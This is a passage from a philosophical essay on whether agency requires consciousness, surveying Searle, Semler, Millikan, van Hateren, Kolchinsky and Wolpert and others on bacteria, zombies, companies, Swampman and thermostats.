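2. No description of behaviour or neurons fully specifies an aspectual shape.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing of it exists except neurons and what they are doing.
4. An unconscious belief or desire has an aspectual shape all the same, so it must get that shape from a relation to something else.
5. The only thing that could supply it is a conscious thought or experience that the state could become.

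Searle concluded that every unconscious intentional state could in principle be conscious, and called this the connection principle. It allows for beliefs that persist through dreamless sleep. It also implies that if bacteria cannot be conscious, a bacterium only behaves as if it wanted sugar. The same is true of a company, unless it could have experiences beyond those of its staff, and of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is organized and behaves exactly as a human does but has no experience.

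Ludwig accepts the connection principle but thinks Searle's argument for it fails. Even if a complete description of someone's neurons would not logically entail what he wants, the neurons might still cause his desire to have its aspectual shape, and then there is no need to look for anything else. Suppose instead that the neurons do not cause it. If neurons never cause aspectual shape, they don't cause it in conscious states either, but Searle holds that they do. If only the neurons involved in unconscious states fail to cause it, the argument has assumed what it was meant to prove. Ludwig suspects that a better argument would start from the question of what makes an unconscious belief one person's and not another's. That question suits the consciousness view, which is based on the thought that an action must be somebody's.

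Ned Block objected to the phrase "in principle". Searle allowed that some people might have a desire for water that a blockage keeps from ever becoming conscious, and that it would still be a desire because they have the brain state that goes with a conscious desire in the rest of us. Block's counterexample is the "ng" in "singer", which many English speakers pronounce differently from the "ng" in "finger". They extend the difference to invented words as if following a rule, but they are not aware of one. Block imagines a species whose members share the relevant brain state and are aware of applying the rule. By Searle's reasoning, English speakers merely have a blockage, and their rule is potentially conscious too. Anyone could imagine such a species for any unconscious state, so the principle would exclude none of the unconscious rules Searle wanted it to exclude.

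In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore consider a version of the principle on which only creatures capable of consciousness can have intentional states. They find this plausible but too weak to challenge cognitive science, which studies unconscious states in creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. A stronger version, on which each unconscious state could itself have been conscious, would challenge it, but they doubt that version is true. When someone has a word on the tip of the tongue, the half-remembered word leads them to guess words with the right first letter and number of syllables. Once the word comes to mind, its effects are quite different. If a state's effects help make it the state it is, that very state perhaps could not have been conscious, just as some shouts could not have been whispers.

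The version that matters for agency, however, is the one they set aside, because it concerns creatures with no consciousness at all. Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle never explains why it should be true, and relies instead on being unable to think of anything except potential consciousness that could distinguish real content from as-if content. They ask why relative humidity could not distinguish them instead.

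### Content that comes from experience

Terence Horgan and John Tienson offered more of an explanation in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002). They argued that experience itself fixes what some of our thoughts are about, a position that philosophers call phenomenal intentionality. An argument from this position to a conclusion about agency would go like this:

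1. What it is like to think something varies with what one is thinking. In one of their examples, thinking about rabbits is a different experience from thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts.
2. Two beings whose experiences matched throughout would share much of what they think, even if one were a brain in a vat.
3. So experience by itself fixes one kind of content.
4. All other content depends on content of that kind.
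5. So a being without experience has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and cannot act intentionally.

The examples support the first three steps at most. The fourth step is a much larger claim, since content might have more than one source. Semler describes a woman, Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country and brings her passport when she travels to Zurich, though there is nothing it is like for her to hold that belief. A defender of the fourth step can answer that the belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts Kaitlyn would have if she considered the matter. Semler also points out that the most popular theories of belief explain it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, and that none of them mentions experience. But someone who accepts the fourth step thinks all these theories leave out where content comes from, so their popularity is a weak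 objection.

The two views disagree most clearly about the zombie. An observer who credits it with a desire for water can correctly predict that it will say it is thirsty, walk to the tap and fill a glass. For Dennett, the success of such predictions is enough for the zombie to have the desire. Someone who accepts the fourth step must say that the zombie wants nothing and so is not really getting itself a drink. Further observation would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

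### Steward on settling

Steward starts from bodies and freedom instead of mental content. Her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), as quoted in a reader's blog post, *A Metaphysics for Freedom #3* (2020), lists features of our mature concept of agency. An agent can move at least part of something we would think of as its body. It is "a centre of some form of subjectivity". It has at least rudimentary states such as trying, wanting or perceiving, and it settles how parts of its body move.

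Settling matters most in her theory. Before a cat jumps, it must be open whether it will, and the cat settles the question by jumping. If earlier events had already made the jump inevitable, the cat would have settled nothing. Steward therefore concludes that agency is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She thinks many animals have this power. One could argue from settling to subjectivity as follows:

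1. An agent itself settles how parts of its body move.
2. If processes inside a thing fully account for its movements, the thing itself settles nothing.
3. A thing contributes something beyond the processes inside it only if it is a subject that wants, tries or perceives.
4. So every agent is a subject.

The third premise needs more support. A biologist might say that an organism is more than the processes inside it because it keeps them all going, whether or not it feels anything.

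Steward's list may also require less than the consciousness view does. A creature might have "some form of subjectivity" because some things are near it or useful to it, and this does not obviously require experience. The list also describes a concept that people develop from infancy. A defender of the recognition view could accept all of it as an account of what people expect of agents and still ask, as with bitterness and poison, whether the expected features are what makes something an agent. If they are, a bacterium without subjectivity does not act, even though it moves its own body, and neither does a company, which has no body to move.

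### Blindsight and companies

An obvious objection is that people do many things without being aware of them. Semler mentions drivers who do not notice each press of the brake, but driving is a poor example of action without consciousness. Searle had already answered that a driver on "automatic pilot" is conscious of the road at the edge of attention, and would otherwise crash. Block thought it possible that the driver experiences the red light but cannot recall it afterwards.

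Blindsight is a better candidate for agency without consciousness. People with damage to the visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet point to objects there far more accurately than chance when asked to guess. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man, blind after two strokes, who walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles in it. Sight apparently guided his steps without any experience of seeing, although some psychologists suspect that a faint experience remains in such cases. But he was conscious and had consciously decided to walk. His case shows that an action can include adjustments the agent is unaware of, which is consistent with all three claims.

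Defenders of the consciousness view can even cite blindsight as evidence. Patients seldom act on what they see in this way unless prompted, which suggests that they need conscious sight to act on their own initiative. However, the information is missing from their reasoning and reports as well as from their experience. Block calls a state "access conscious" if it is available for reasoning and report, and Semler agrees that moral agents need such states. Since blindsight removes both access and experience, it cannot show which one spontaneous action requires.

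Companies are a different kind of counterexample. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it has some states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and can act on both. They argue that some organized groups meet this definition and that a group's attitudes may differ from those of most of its members.

| | Is the price fair? | Do the products fit? | Should we buy? |
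|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the directors vote on the two conditions and the company follows the result, it will buy the rival even though two of the three directors think it should not. The decision is hard to attribute to anyone but the company, and few people think that a company feels anything.

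Companies do not show that agency can exist without any consciousness, because their directors are conscious. Semler notes that defenders of a consciousness requirement might say that group agency arises from the members' consciousness, so she avoids resting her argument on groups. But that defence changes the view to require only that something in the agent has experiences, not the agent itself. A defender who dislikes this result can deny that companies act, and treat statements about what a company decided as shorthand for what its directors did under its rules.

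### Himma on praise and blame

The argument that moral agents must be conscious does not need a general theory of content. Himma's version is roughly this:

1. A moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong.
2. To know right from wrong, it must understand moral concepts, grasp basic moral principles, recognize which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle to clear cases.
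3. Free choice and each of these abilities presuppose consciousness.
4. So every moral agent is conscious.

Nearly all the disagreement is about the third premise. According to Semler, Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If so, anything that acts for reasons it has weighed and understood is conscious. The argument does not cover the dogs Himma discusses, which act without deliberating.

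Himma also argues that it is irrational to praise or punish something that cannot feel pride or shame. But whether someone deserves praise or punishment is a separate question from whether it would affect him. People condemn dead tyrants, who can no longer feel ashamed. Himma could reply that the tyrants were able to feel shame when they acted, but he would still need to explain why blame should depend on that ability.

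### Semler's robot

Semler imagines philosophers helping computer scientists build a robotic moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that it could still have the four capacities that people are most likely to think require consciousness: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

To act, the robot would need beliefs, desires and intentions, but she argues that none of these has to be felt. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but wanting it doesn't feel like anything to her, and neither need her further aim of sharing what she knows. If getting what one wants causes pleasure, that pleasure is distinct from the desire, although some philosophers define desire by it. Intending something mainly means having a plan.

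These examples are problematic because Thea is conscious. A word in a dictionary can get its meaning from other words, but not every word can. Similarly, Thea's wish for a marker may count as a desire only because some things ultimately feel good or bad to her. Semler doubts that even Thea's ultimate aims must involve feeling, but does not rule it out.

Moral agents also need moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. Semler thinks that having a concept is, roughly, being able to use it correctly in sophisticated ways. By this standard, the robot could have even the concept of pain, since it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks this is not enough, and compares moral concepts to the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that identified colours could make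 most of the inferences about red that sighted people make, but she would not grasp how colours affect moods. Semler replies that she could learn this from other people or from neuroscience.

A defender of the consciousness view might concede that the robot would know all these facts but object that it would have to take the most important one, that pain is bad, on trust. People know this because they have felt pain. This difference is real, but many people have taken their moral rules on trust, and others still hold them responsible for breaking those rules.

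Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose the quickest way home for Aleks would injure a bystander. He must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against going that way, and be able to choose another route because of it. The robot could do all three. For example, it could recognize pain by its neural signs without feeling anything. Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler answers that this is how humans usually respond to reasons, but not the only way, and that feelings often pull people in the wrong direction. If a woman's decisions consistently took account of moral considerations, we would not call her unresponsive on learning that her feelings had played no part.

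But a thermostat also changes what it does when the facts change, so something must distinguish treating a fact as a reason from merely being affected by it. Semler answers that the robot would want to do what is right and believe that helping is right. Her case for responsiveness to reasons therefore depends on her case for action and is open to the same objection about desire.

Semler explains moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. But psychopaths can represent other people's feelings well and hardly share them, which suggests to Elisa Aaltola that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents, but bad ones,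 or may fail to be moral agents because of their other problems with governing themselves. She also points out that people understand wrongs they have never suffered. For example, they can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like.

Véliz has a good answer to the octopus example. Everyone who understands the wrong has felt some pain, and that may be enough to make sense of the rest. Semler counters that having been sad is not enough for a woman to understand depression. But this shows only that a little experience is not enough for understanding, while Véliz claims that understanding is impossible without any experience. Semler concedes that her own claim is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness.

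Véliz also doubts that a being without feelings could care about morality enough to act on it. Semler replies that it could want other people to be well off, and that most philosophers reject the idea that everyone acts only for their own pleasure. She then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no good reason to excuse the zombie just because it does not know what being harmed feels like. She accepts that this argument will not persuade philosophers who explain responsibility through emotions such as resentment and guilt.

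She claims that defenders of the consciousness requirement now have to at least say what the robot lacks. Many cannot easily do so, because they accept that beliefs and desires are whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour. Those who think all content depends on experience can answer that the robot has no beliefs or desires, but they still have to defend that theory of content.

### If consciousness evolved for flexible action

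Evolution may have linked consciousness and agency even if neither logically requires the other. Fitch, Allen and Roskies, in *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, report wide agreement that consciousness makes cognition more flexible, though researchers have different ideas about how. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect consciousness with a nearly unlimited form of associative learning, which combines information from several senses with memory and an evaluation of what is good or bad for the animal. They find such learning in vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and some arthropods, and treat it as a marker of minimal phenomenal consciousness. Brown and Birch suggest that felt pleasure and displeasure give an animal a common currency, so that one that is thirsty, hungry and in danger can decide what to do first by comparing how good or bad each prospect feels.

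If any such proposal is right, flexible action in an animal is good evidence that the animal is conscious. The proposal would also help explain why many people find it obvious that agents must be conscious. Almost every flexible agent our ancestors met would have been conscious, so our ancestors would rarely have needed to distinguish between agency and consciousness.

The proposals do not show that flexible action requires consciousness. Fitch and colleagues' comparison of research on consciousness with research on feathers shows why. Flight feathers are suited to flight and help birds fly, but bats and aeroplanes fly without them. Likewise, animals on Earth could have come to act flexibly through consciousness even if there are other ways to do so.

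Consciousness may not be an adaptation. Fitch and colleagues describe Irina Mikhalevich's suggestion that either sensory experience or the feeling that things are good or bad might be adaptive, with the other a by-product. The thump of a heart is a by-product, since it accompanies pumping in every healthy animal with a heart but does not move blood. If consciousness were like the thump, it would be a reliable sign of flexible action without contributing to it.

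Fitch and colleagues also think that the search for a function counts against the possibility of zombies. Natural selection can favour only what affects behaviour. If experience has a function that nothing else performs, a being without experience could not do everything that we do, so zombies would be impossible. They acknowledge that someone who thinks zombies are possible could accuse them of begging the question. To rule zombies out, they would need to show that nothing else *could* perform the function, and the history of animals shows only what did perform it. Philosophers who discuss zombies also tend to ask whether the idea of a zombie is coherent, which does not depend on whether one could have evolved.

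Even if flexible action required consciousness, simpler action might not. A bacterium swimming towards sugar does not need unlimited learning or a common currency of feeling. Whether its swimming counts as action depends on what the simplest kind of agency requires.

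## The view that agency consists in responses that matter to fitness

On the fitness view, the simplest kind of agency requires that the agent have something at stake. A hungry wolf and a falling rock can both kill a person, but only the wolf will be better or worse off because of what it does next. So the wolf turns when its prey turns, gives up a chase that becomes too tiring and keeps away from fire, while the rock falls the same way whoever is underneath. When our ancestors saw something start moving by itself or respond promptly to them, it was usually a creature that, like the wolf, had something at stake.

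On the fitness view, a system is an agent because things can go well or badly for it. Such systems, which those cues tracked, are a good candidate for what Sims thought "agent" refers to, namely whatever the human detection mechanism correctly detects. However, the main accounts of such systems began with questions about meaning, life or information, not with recognition heuristics. They differ on why things can go well or badly for a system: a history of selection, the work of staying alive, an internal estimate of fitness, or a dependence on information.

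### Selected history

Ruth Millikan explained function by history in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that explains why the trait exists now. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is a heart's function. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function. Because this kind of function depends on the past, a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased.

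The same idea gives an account of meaning. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) illustrates it with a well-known example. A frog flicks out its tongue at small black spots. Selection favoured this habit because such spots were usually flies, which are good for frogs. So the spot means a fly to the frog, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. This explanation does not depend on what the frog consciously experiences.

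The bacterium qualifies in the same way. Its ancestors tumbled less while the sugar was increasing, which brought them to food, so they left more descendants than their rivals. The function of its swimming is therefore to reach food, and a bacterium that ends up in poison has failed to do this.

It is harder to say what the bacterium's internal states are about. Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria containing tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, point them north and downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. If someone moved such a bacterium to the southern hemisphere, its magnets would lead it up to its death. One could say that the magnets misrepresent where the oxygen-free water is, or that they correctly represent magnetic north and the bacterium is unlucky. Millikan preferred the first description, because oxygen-free water is what made the swimming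 useful in the past. Dretske thought that nothing in so simple a creature settled which description was right.

Dretske also set a higher standard for acting on a reason. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he required that the animal itself have learned the response. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a bar while a tone is sounding. A state of its brain indicates the tone, and the reward connects that state to pressing. From then on, the state makes the rat press *because* it indicates the tone. Dretske held that natural selection does not do this for an individual. It explains why a population consists of bacteria that tumble in a certain way, but not why any particular bacterium does. On his view, a bacterium that inherits its responses and never learns does not act for reasons, even though it has functions.

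Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that accounts of this kind apply only to things that undergo natural selection, so it is unclear what the accounts imply about the earliest cells or about organisms built in a laboratory. They also object that these accounts make what a system's states mean now depend on events long before the system existed. Yet the first cell that could swim away from poison presumably needed to do so as much as its descendants did.

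### The work of staying alive

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde look for the stakes in a system's present activity. They start by describing an agent as something that acts by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment, a description they hope nobody will dispute. From this they derive three conditions and hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

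On this view, an agent must have individuality, meaning that it marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, itself an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them together and the materials they need to continue.

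Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is difficult to pin down. An agent need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can one simply measure which side influences the other more. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it travel through the air in much the same way, with gravity doing nearly all the work, but only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, each affects how the other changes:

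dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E).

So far the two are on equal terms. But F and G also depend on background conditions, such as whether there is ground underfoot, and during some intervals the agent alters one of these, p, through its own state:

Δp = H(S).

The diver does this in the moment when she pushes off. The environment typically does not do the same to her, although accidents happen.

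Normativity is the condition that the system regulates the interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a cell can fail, because it will fall apart unless its reactions run at certain rates and its surroundings stay within certain limits. There are things the cell ought to do because its existence is precarious, so nobody has to impose the norm from outside.

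Barandiaran and colleagues give examples that meet some of these conditions but not all. Someone with the tremors of Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of the movements, but no norm governs the tremors. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what its body needs, but the mother is acting, not the kitten. Water that enters a cell by osmosis may benefit the cell, but the cell has not done anything. They count a bacterium swimming up a chemical gradient as an agent because it produces itself, drives its own movement and stays alive by doing so. A candle flame also keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it would not qualify because it does not adjust when the wax runs low.

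The bacterium may not qualify as an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' account, which requires its swimming to depend on its metabolism. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that a part which follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the agent is in, acts on the agent like an outside constraint. A sensor that steers a cell towards a chemical it cannot use seems to be such a part. They could answer that the cell still has to power its own swimming, but the person with tremors also powers their own movements. Millikan's account avoids this problem because it treats the bacterium as making the same kind of mistake as the frog with the pellet.

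Their definition does not mention reproduction or require life. The self-sustaining network could consist of habits or of patterns of brain activity, provided that each process depends on others in the network and would run down without them. A later paper, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025), applies the approach to purposive systems from the simplest protocells to humans. This breadth helps the approach account for people who risk their lives for a cause, since they may be maintaining an identity other than their biological one. But the more things can count as self-maintenance, the easier it becomes to find some identity that any given action maintains.

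### An internal estimate of fitness

In *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, van Hateren (2013) argues that treating survival as a goal of living things assumes that existing is better than not existing, which makes no sense for an ordinary physical system. A cell that stops maintaining itself will cease to exist, but that doesn't explain why ceasing to exist would be bad for the cell. He doesn't think natural selection supplies goals either, since it leaves behind organisms that only look as if they wanted to survive, because the others died. He argues that a small addition to natural selection turns these apparent goals into real ones.

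The addition is a feedback loop, which van Hateren (2014), in *Consciousness Results when Communication Modifies the Form of Self-Estimated Fitness*, describes for behaviour:

1. At any moment an organism has a true fitness, the number of offspring it can expect over its lifetime. This falls when it becomes seriously ill and rises again if it recovers.
2. The organism cannot observe its true fitness, but it can respond to rough signs of it, such as a lack of nutrients in its body or the presence of food nearby. Together these amount to an estimate, which is spread through its physiology and which it need not be aware of.
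3. When the estimate is low, the organism varies its behaviour a lot. When the estimate is high, it varies its behaviour only a little.
4. The variation has no particular direction, because the organism does not know what would help.
5. The new behaviour changes its true fitness, which changes the estimate, which changes how much it varies its behaviour next.

Random changes can have a consistent result if their size or frequency depends on current conditions. Suppose an animal moves between two patches of ground, one good and one bad. Each hour it has a 50 per cent chance of leaving if it is in the bad patch and a 10 per cent chance if it is in the good one. In the long run it will spend 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent, of its time in the good patch, even though it never compares the two or knows which way to go.

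The evidence for such loops comes from mutation rather than behaviour. Cells stressed by toxins or hunger, for example, mutate more. Most of these mutations are harmful, but some may let a descendant survive. In van Hateren's simulations, populations whose mutation rates fell as their estimated fitness rose competed with populations whose rates were fixed, and gradually drove them to extinction. He could make the simulated organisms' fitness estimates as accurate as he liked, but he found similar results when the estimates were somewhat inaccurate. The simulations show that such a loop could evolve, but not that it governs what animals do.

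Van Hateren calls a high estimate of fitness a genuine goal because the estimate belongs to the organism and helps to produce its behaviour, whereas high true fitness is only a result of past selection. Organisms can also differ in what they take into account, but only within limits, because an estimate that is too inaccurate will not last. What an organism takes into account is what matters to it, which he calls its intrinsic meaning. Over many turns of the loop, the organism's behaviour becomes neither fixed in advance nor merely random, which he regards as an elementary form of agency.

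The "homeostat", a machine built in 1948 by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, makes this conclusion doubtful. It rewired itself at random whenever one of its variables left a safe range, and stopped when it found an arrangement that kept the variable inside. This is much the same loop, yet few people would say that anything mattered to the homeostat. Van Hateren could reply that the machine was tracking its stability and not its fitness. That would mean the loop produces a genuine goal only when it tracks fitness. But he had said that fitness alone provides only "as if" goals, so he would need to explain how the two together provide a real one.

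The bacterium's swimming closely resembles the loop, because the sugar affects only how often the bacterium tumbles, not which way it goes next. But a change in sugar is a very crude estimate of fitness. Van Hateren also separates the loop from responses that selection has built in because they usually work, and the rule for tumbling might be one of those.

He also derives consciousness from the loop. Some animals, he suggests, communicate in ways that change how each partner estimates its own fitness, as when a mother and infant bond and come to value each other. To do this they have to make part of what matters to them explicit, and he conjectures that subjective experience accompanies the change. He compares this to a changing electric field producing a magnetic field. The comparison shows that a change in one physical property can produce another, but physicists can measure magnetic fields,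 and the theory doesn't explain why altering an estimate should feel like anything. If he is right, agency came long before consciousness and made it possible, and the consciousness view is wrong to put consciousness first.

### Information needed for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition of semantic information that applies to any physical system, whether a rock, a hurricane or a cell, regardless of how the system came about. A system's state may be correlated with its environment's in many ways, most of which make no difference to the system. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing.

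To find out whether a piece of information is necessary, one scrambles it and compares the results. Suppose that 90 per cent of bacteria survive for a day when they can sense which way the sugar increases. Now scramble the signal, so that their sensors fire as before but the firing no longer depends on where the sugar is, and suppose that 60 per cent survive. The signal is worth 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points of survival. In general, if V measures how well the system keeps itself in existence, the value of the information is

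ΔV = V(intact) − V(scrambled).

A signal's value can be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. If 40 per cent of the mutants survive with the signal intact and 60 per cent survive with it scrambled, the signal's value is −20 percentage points. They use this to explain how a system can be mistaken about its environment.

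The value of a signal is separate from the amount of information it contains. A creature might know which of two equally likely places contains its food, which is one bit of information, and also have 1,000 bits about its surroundings that do not affect its survival. Scrambling those 1,000 bits would not harm the creature, so it has one bit of semantic information out of 1,001, an efficiency of about 0.1 per cent.

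Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy as their measure of V, rather than the chance of survival. Entropy here means how widely a system's possible states are spread, and it is low when the system is almost certain to be in one of a few states. There are vastly more ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms into something dead than into a living cell, so a system with high entropy is very unlikely to be alive.

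In the bacteria example, suppose, unrealistically, that a living bacterium is equally likely to be in any of 4 states and a dead one in any of 1,024. The entropy is then about 3.3 bits with 90 per cent alive and about 6.2 bits with 60 per cent alive, so by this measure the signal is worth about 2.9 bits instead of 30 percentage points. This measure has the advantage that nobody has to specify which states count as alive, which would be extremely hard for a real bacterium. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. If all the bacteria died and froze into the same arrangement, their entropy would be very low. Low entropy also does not show that a system has remained the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have it.

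They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many of them crumble within a year. A hurricane draws energy from its surroundings and is much more active than a rock, but it would do about as well over any other stretch of warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter might starve if someone moved it to another forest.

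The bird has information stored in its memory, while the bacterium keeps acquiring information as it swims. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure both kinds and leave open which is the better guide to agency. Acquired information seems much better. Suppose that moss grows on the shady side of a wall and lichen on the sunny side, because neither survives on the other side. Swapping patches at random would kill many of them, so by this test the species in each patch carries stored information about the light. But the moss did nothing to reach the shade, since its spores landed on both sides and the ones in the sun died.

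A scientist also has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, and over what period to measure its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundaries and timescales that maximize the amount of semantic information, which might allow a computer to identify agents automatically. They admit that the scientist, not the system, supplies the measure of existence, but they defend it by arguing that nearly any goal requires the system to continue existing. That is plausible for most goals but not all, since a honeybee can die from stinging to defend her hive.

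### Bees, contraception, Swampman and the thermostat

The four accounts agree on the wolf and nearly agree on the bacterium, but they disagree on stranger cases. The verdicts below follow from the definitions, and some of the cases do not appear in the accounts.

| | Selected history | Self-maintenance | Estimated fitness | Information for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker bee that stings and dies | Agent | Not in stinging, unless the colony is the system | Agent | Not in stinging, unless the colony is the system |
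| Person using contraception | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Swampman | Not at first | Agent | Probably an agent | Agent once it senses things |
| Thermostat | Depends on what counts as selection | Not an agent | Not an agent | Barely, if at all |

Honeybee workers rarely reproduce, but a view that ties agency to fitness can accommodate them through inclusive fitness, a standard concept in biology that also counts an animal's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. A worker passes on copies of her genes by helping her mother, the queen, produce more bees. Selection has shaped her behaviour through those relatives, and van Hateren explicitly allows fitness to include them. Accounts based on survival can also accommodate a sterile worker, since she still has to feed herself and find her way home. It is harder for them to explain what happens when she stings a mammal, tears out her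 own sting and dies. What she knew about the intruder shortened her life, so on these accounts the information has negative value for her, and her response did not help to maintain her. One can treat the colony as the agent instead, but it seems odd for a bee to be an agent when she forages and not when she attacks.

People who use contraception knowingly reduce the number of children they will have. Their behaviour is still consistent with the claim that agency consists in fitness-relevant responses, because whether contraception works greatly affects reproduction, though in the opposite direction from the one selection would favour. A defender of selected history can say that evolution gave humans an ability to plan and that they use it for their own purposes, much as they use their noses to hold up their glasses. Van Hateren's account explains the case most naturally, because it holds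 that a person pursues what her own estimate of her fitness favours, and that estimate can differ from her true fitness.

The fitness view has more trouble with crossword puzzles. Someone who hesitates between two answers and writes one in is plainly acting, but the choice won't affect her survival or reproduction. If every action had to matter to fitness, writing in the answer would not be an action. The view works better as an account of which *systems* are agents. A system would qualify if some of its responses matter to its fitness, and anything else it did with the abilities behind those responses could then be an action. But this version of the view does little to explain why filling in a crossword is an action and a hiccup is not.

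Swampman comes from Donald Davidson's paper *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts, because it had never learned what its words referred to. His worry was about learning, but the example is an even bigger problem for selected-effect accounts. Swampman has no ancestors, so on these accounts its heart is not for pumping, its eyes are not for seeing, and no selected response has succeeded when it leaps away from a falling branch.

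Millikan accepted this consequence. The branch will kill Swampman whatever its origin, so it would not be very convincing to defend the view by comparing Swampman to a perfect banknote that forms by accident in a paper mill. That banknote would not be money, because a banknote's value depends on who issued it. On Dretske's account, Swampman could at least acquire reasons by learning.

Swampman does better on accounts that ignore the past. Its cells maintain themselves exactly as Davidson's did. It also has whatever feedback loop he had, and van Hateren defines fitness by the offspring an organism can expect, which does not depend on its having ancestors. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's framework, Swampman arguably has no stored semantic information at first, because its apparent memory of where Davidson lived matches the world only by luck. If lightning made many such creatures at random, their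 memories would not be correlated with their surroundings. But Swampman starts to acquire semantic information as soon as it looks around.

Most of the accounts easily exclude the thermostat, since it does not produce its own parts, has no estimate of its own prospects, and would last about as long if its readings were scrambled. The selected-history account has more trouble excluding it, although it looks at first like the most biological of the four. Manufacturers keep making the models that control temperature well and drop the ones that do not, so the switch exists because earlier switches worked, and Millikan's definition of function is not limited to living things. The training of neural networks raises a similar question. Requiring agents to reproduce would exclude the thermostat, since a factory makes the copies, but it would also exclude the worker bee, since her colony makes more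 bees and she does not.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert let us redraw a system's boundaries, so their account also covers a version of the thermostat example after all. Suppose the system is a whole house in a cold country. If someone scrambles the thermostat's readings, the pipes may freeze and burst, and after enough winters the house may be a ruin. The house with its thermostat therefore has some information that it needs to go on existing. It is hard to believe that this makes it even slightly an agent, although Levin, who grants the thermostat a simple goal, might accept that it does.

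### Whether agency explains anything

Some biologists and philosophers think it is a mistake to treat organisms as agents. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue for this view in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, volume 38, 2025). They reject the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their view, goal-directed behaviour is something for biologists to explain, and does not itself explain anything in biology.

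DiFrisco and Gawne's clearest example is wound healing. To explain why a cut heals, a biologist describes how chemical signals lead from clotting to inflammation and then to the growth of new cells. Selection has tuned these processes because animals whose wounds healed were more likely to survive. Adding that the organism pursues the goal of healing does not help predict anything further, such as when healing will go wrong and produce a tumour. DiFrisco and Gawne conclude that mechanisms and selection together leave agency with no explanatory role.

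They also doubt that anyone can identify an organism's goals without appealing to selection. Some writers define a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches from many starting points, even after disturbances. By that definition death is a goal of animals, which nobody believes. Judging goals by what seems good for the individual also fails. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they suffer internal bleeding and die soon afterwards, while males kept away from females live longer. Whether the frenzy is adaptive depends on how many offspring it produces.

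Levin and others answer that agency comes in degrees and that human agency grew out of simpler forms. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly, just less well. Flight evolved gradually, but its early stages were not weaker forms of flight. DiFrisco and Gawne suspect that people who call bacteria agents are implicitly borrowing from human psychology. DiFrisco repeated the point to Quanta Magazine (2026), warning against attributing hidden self-awareness to all life.

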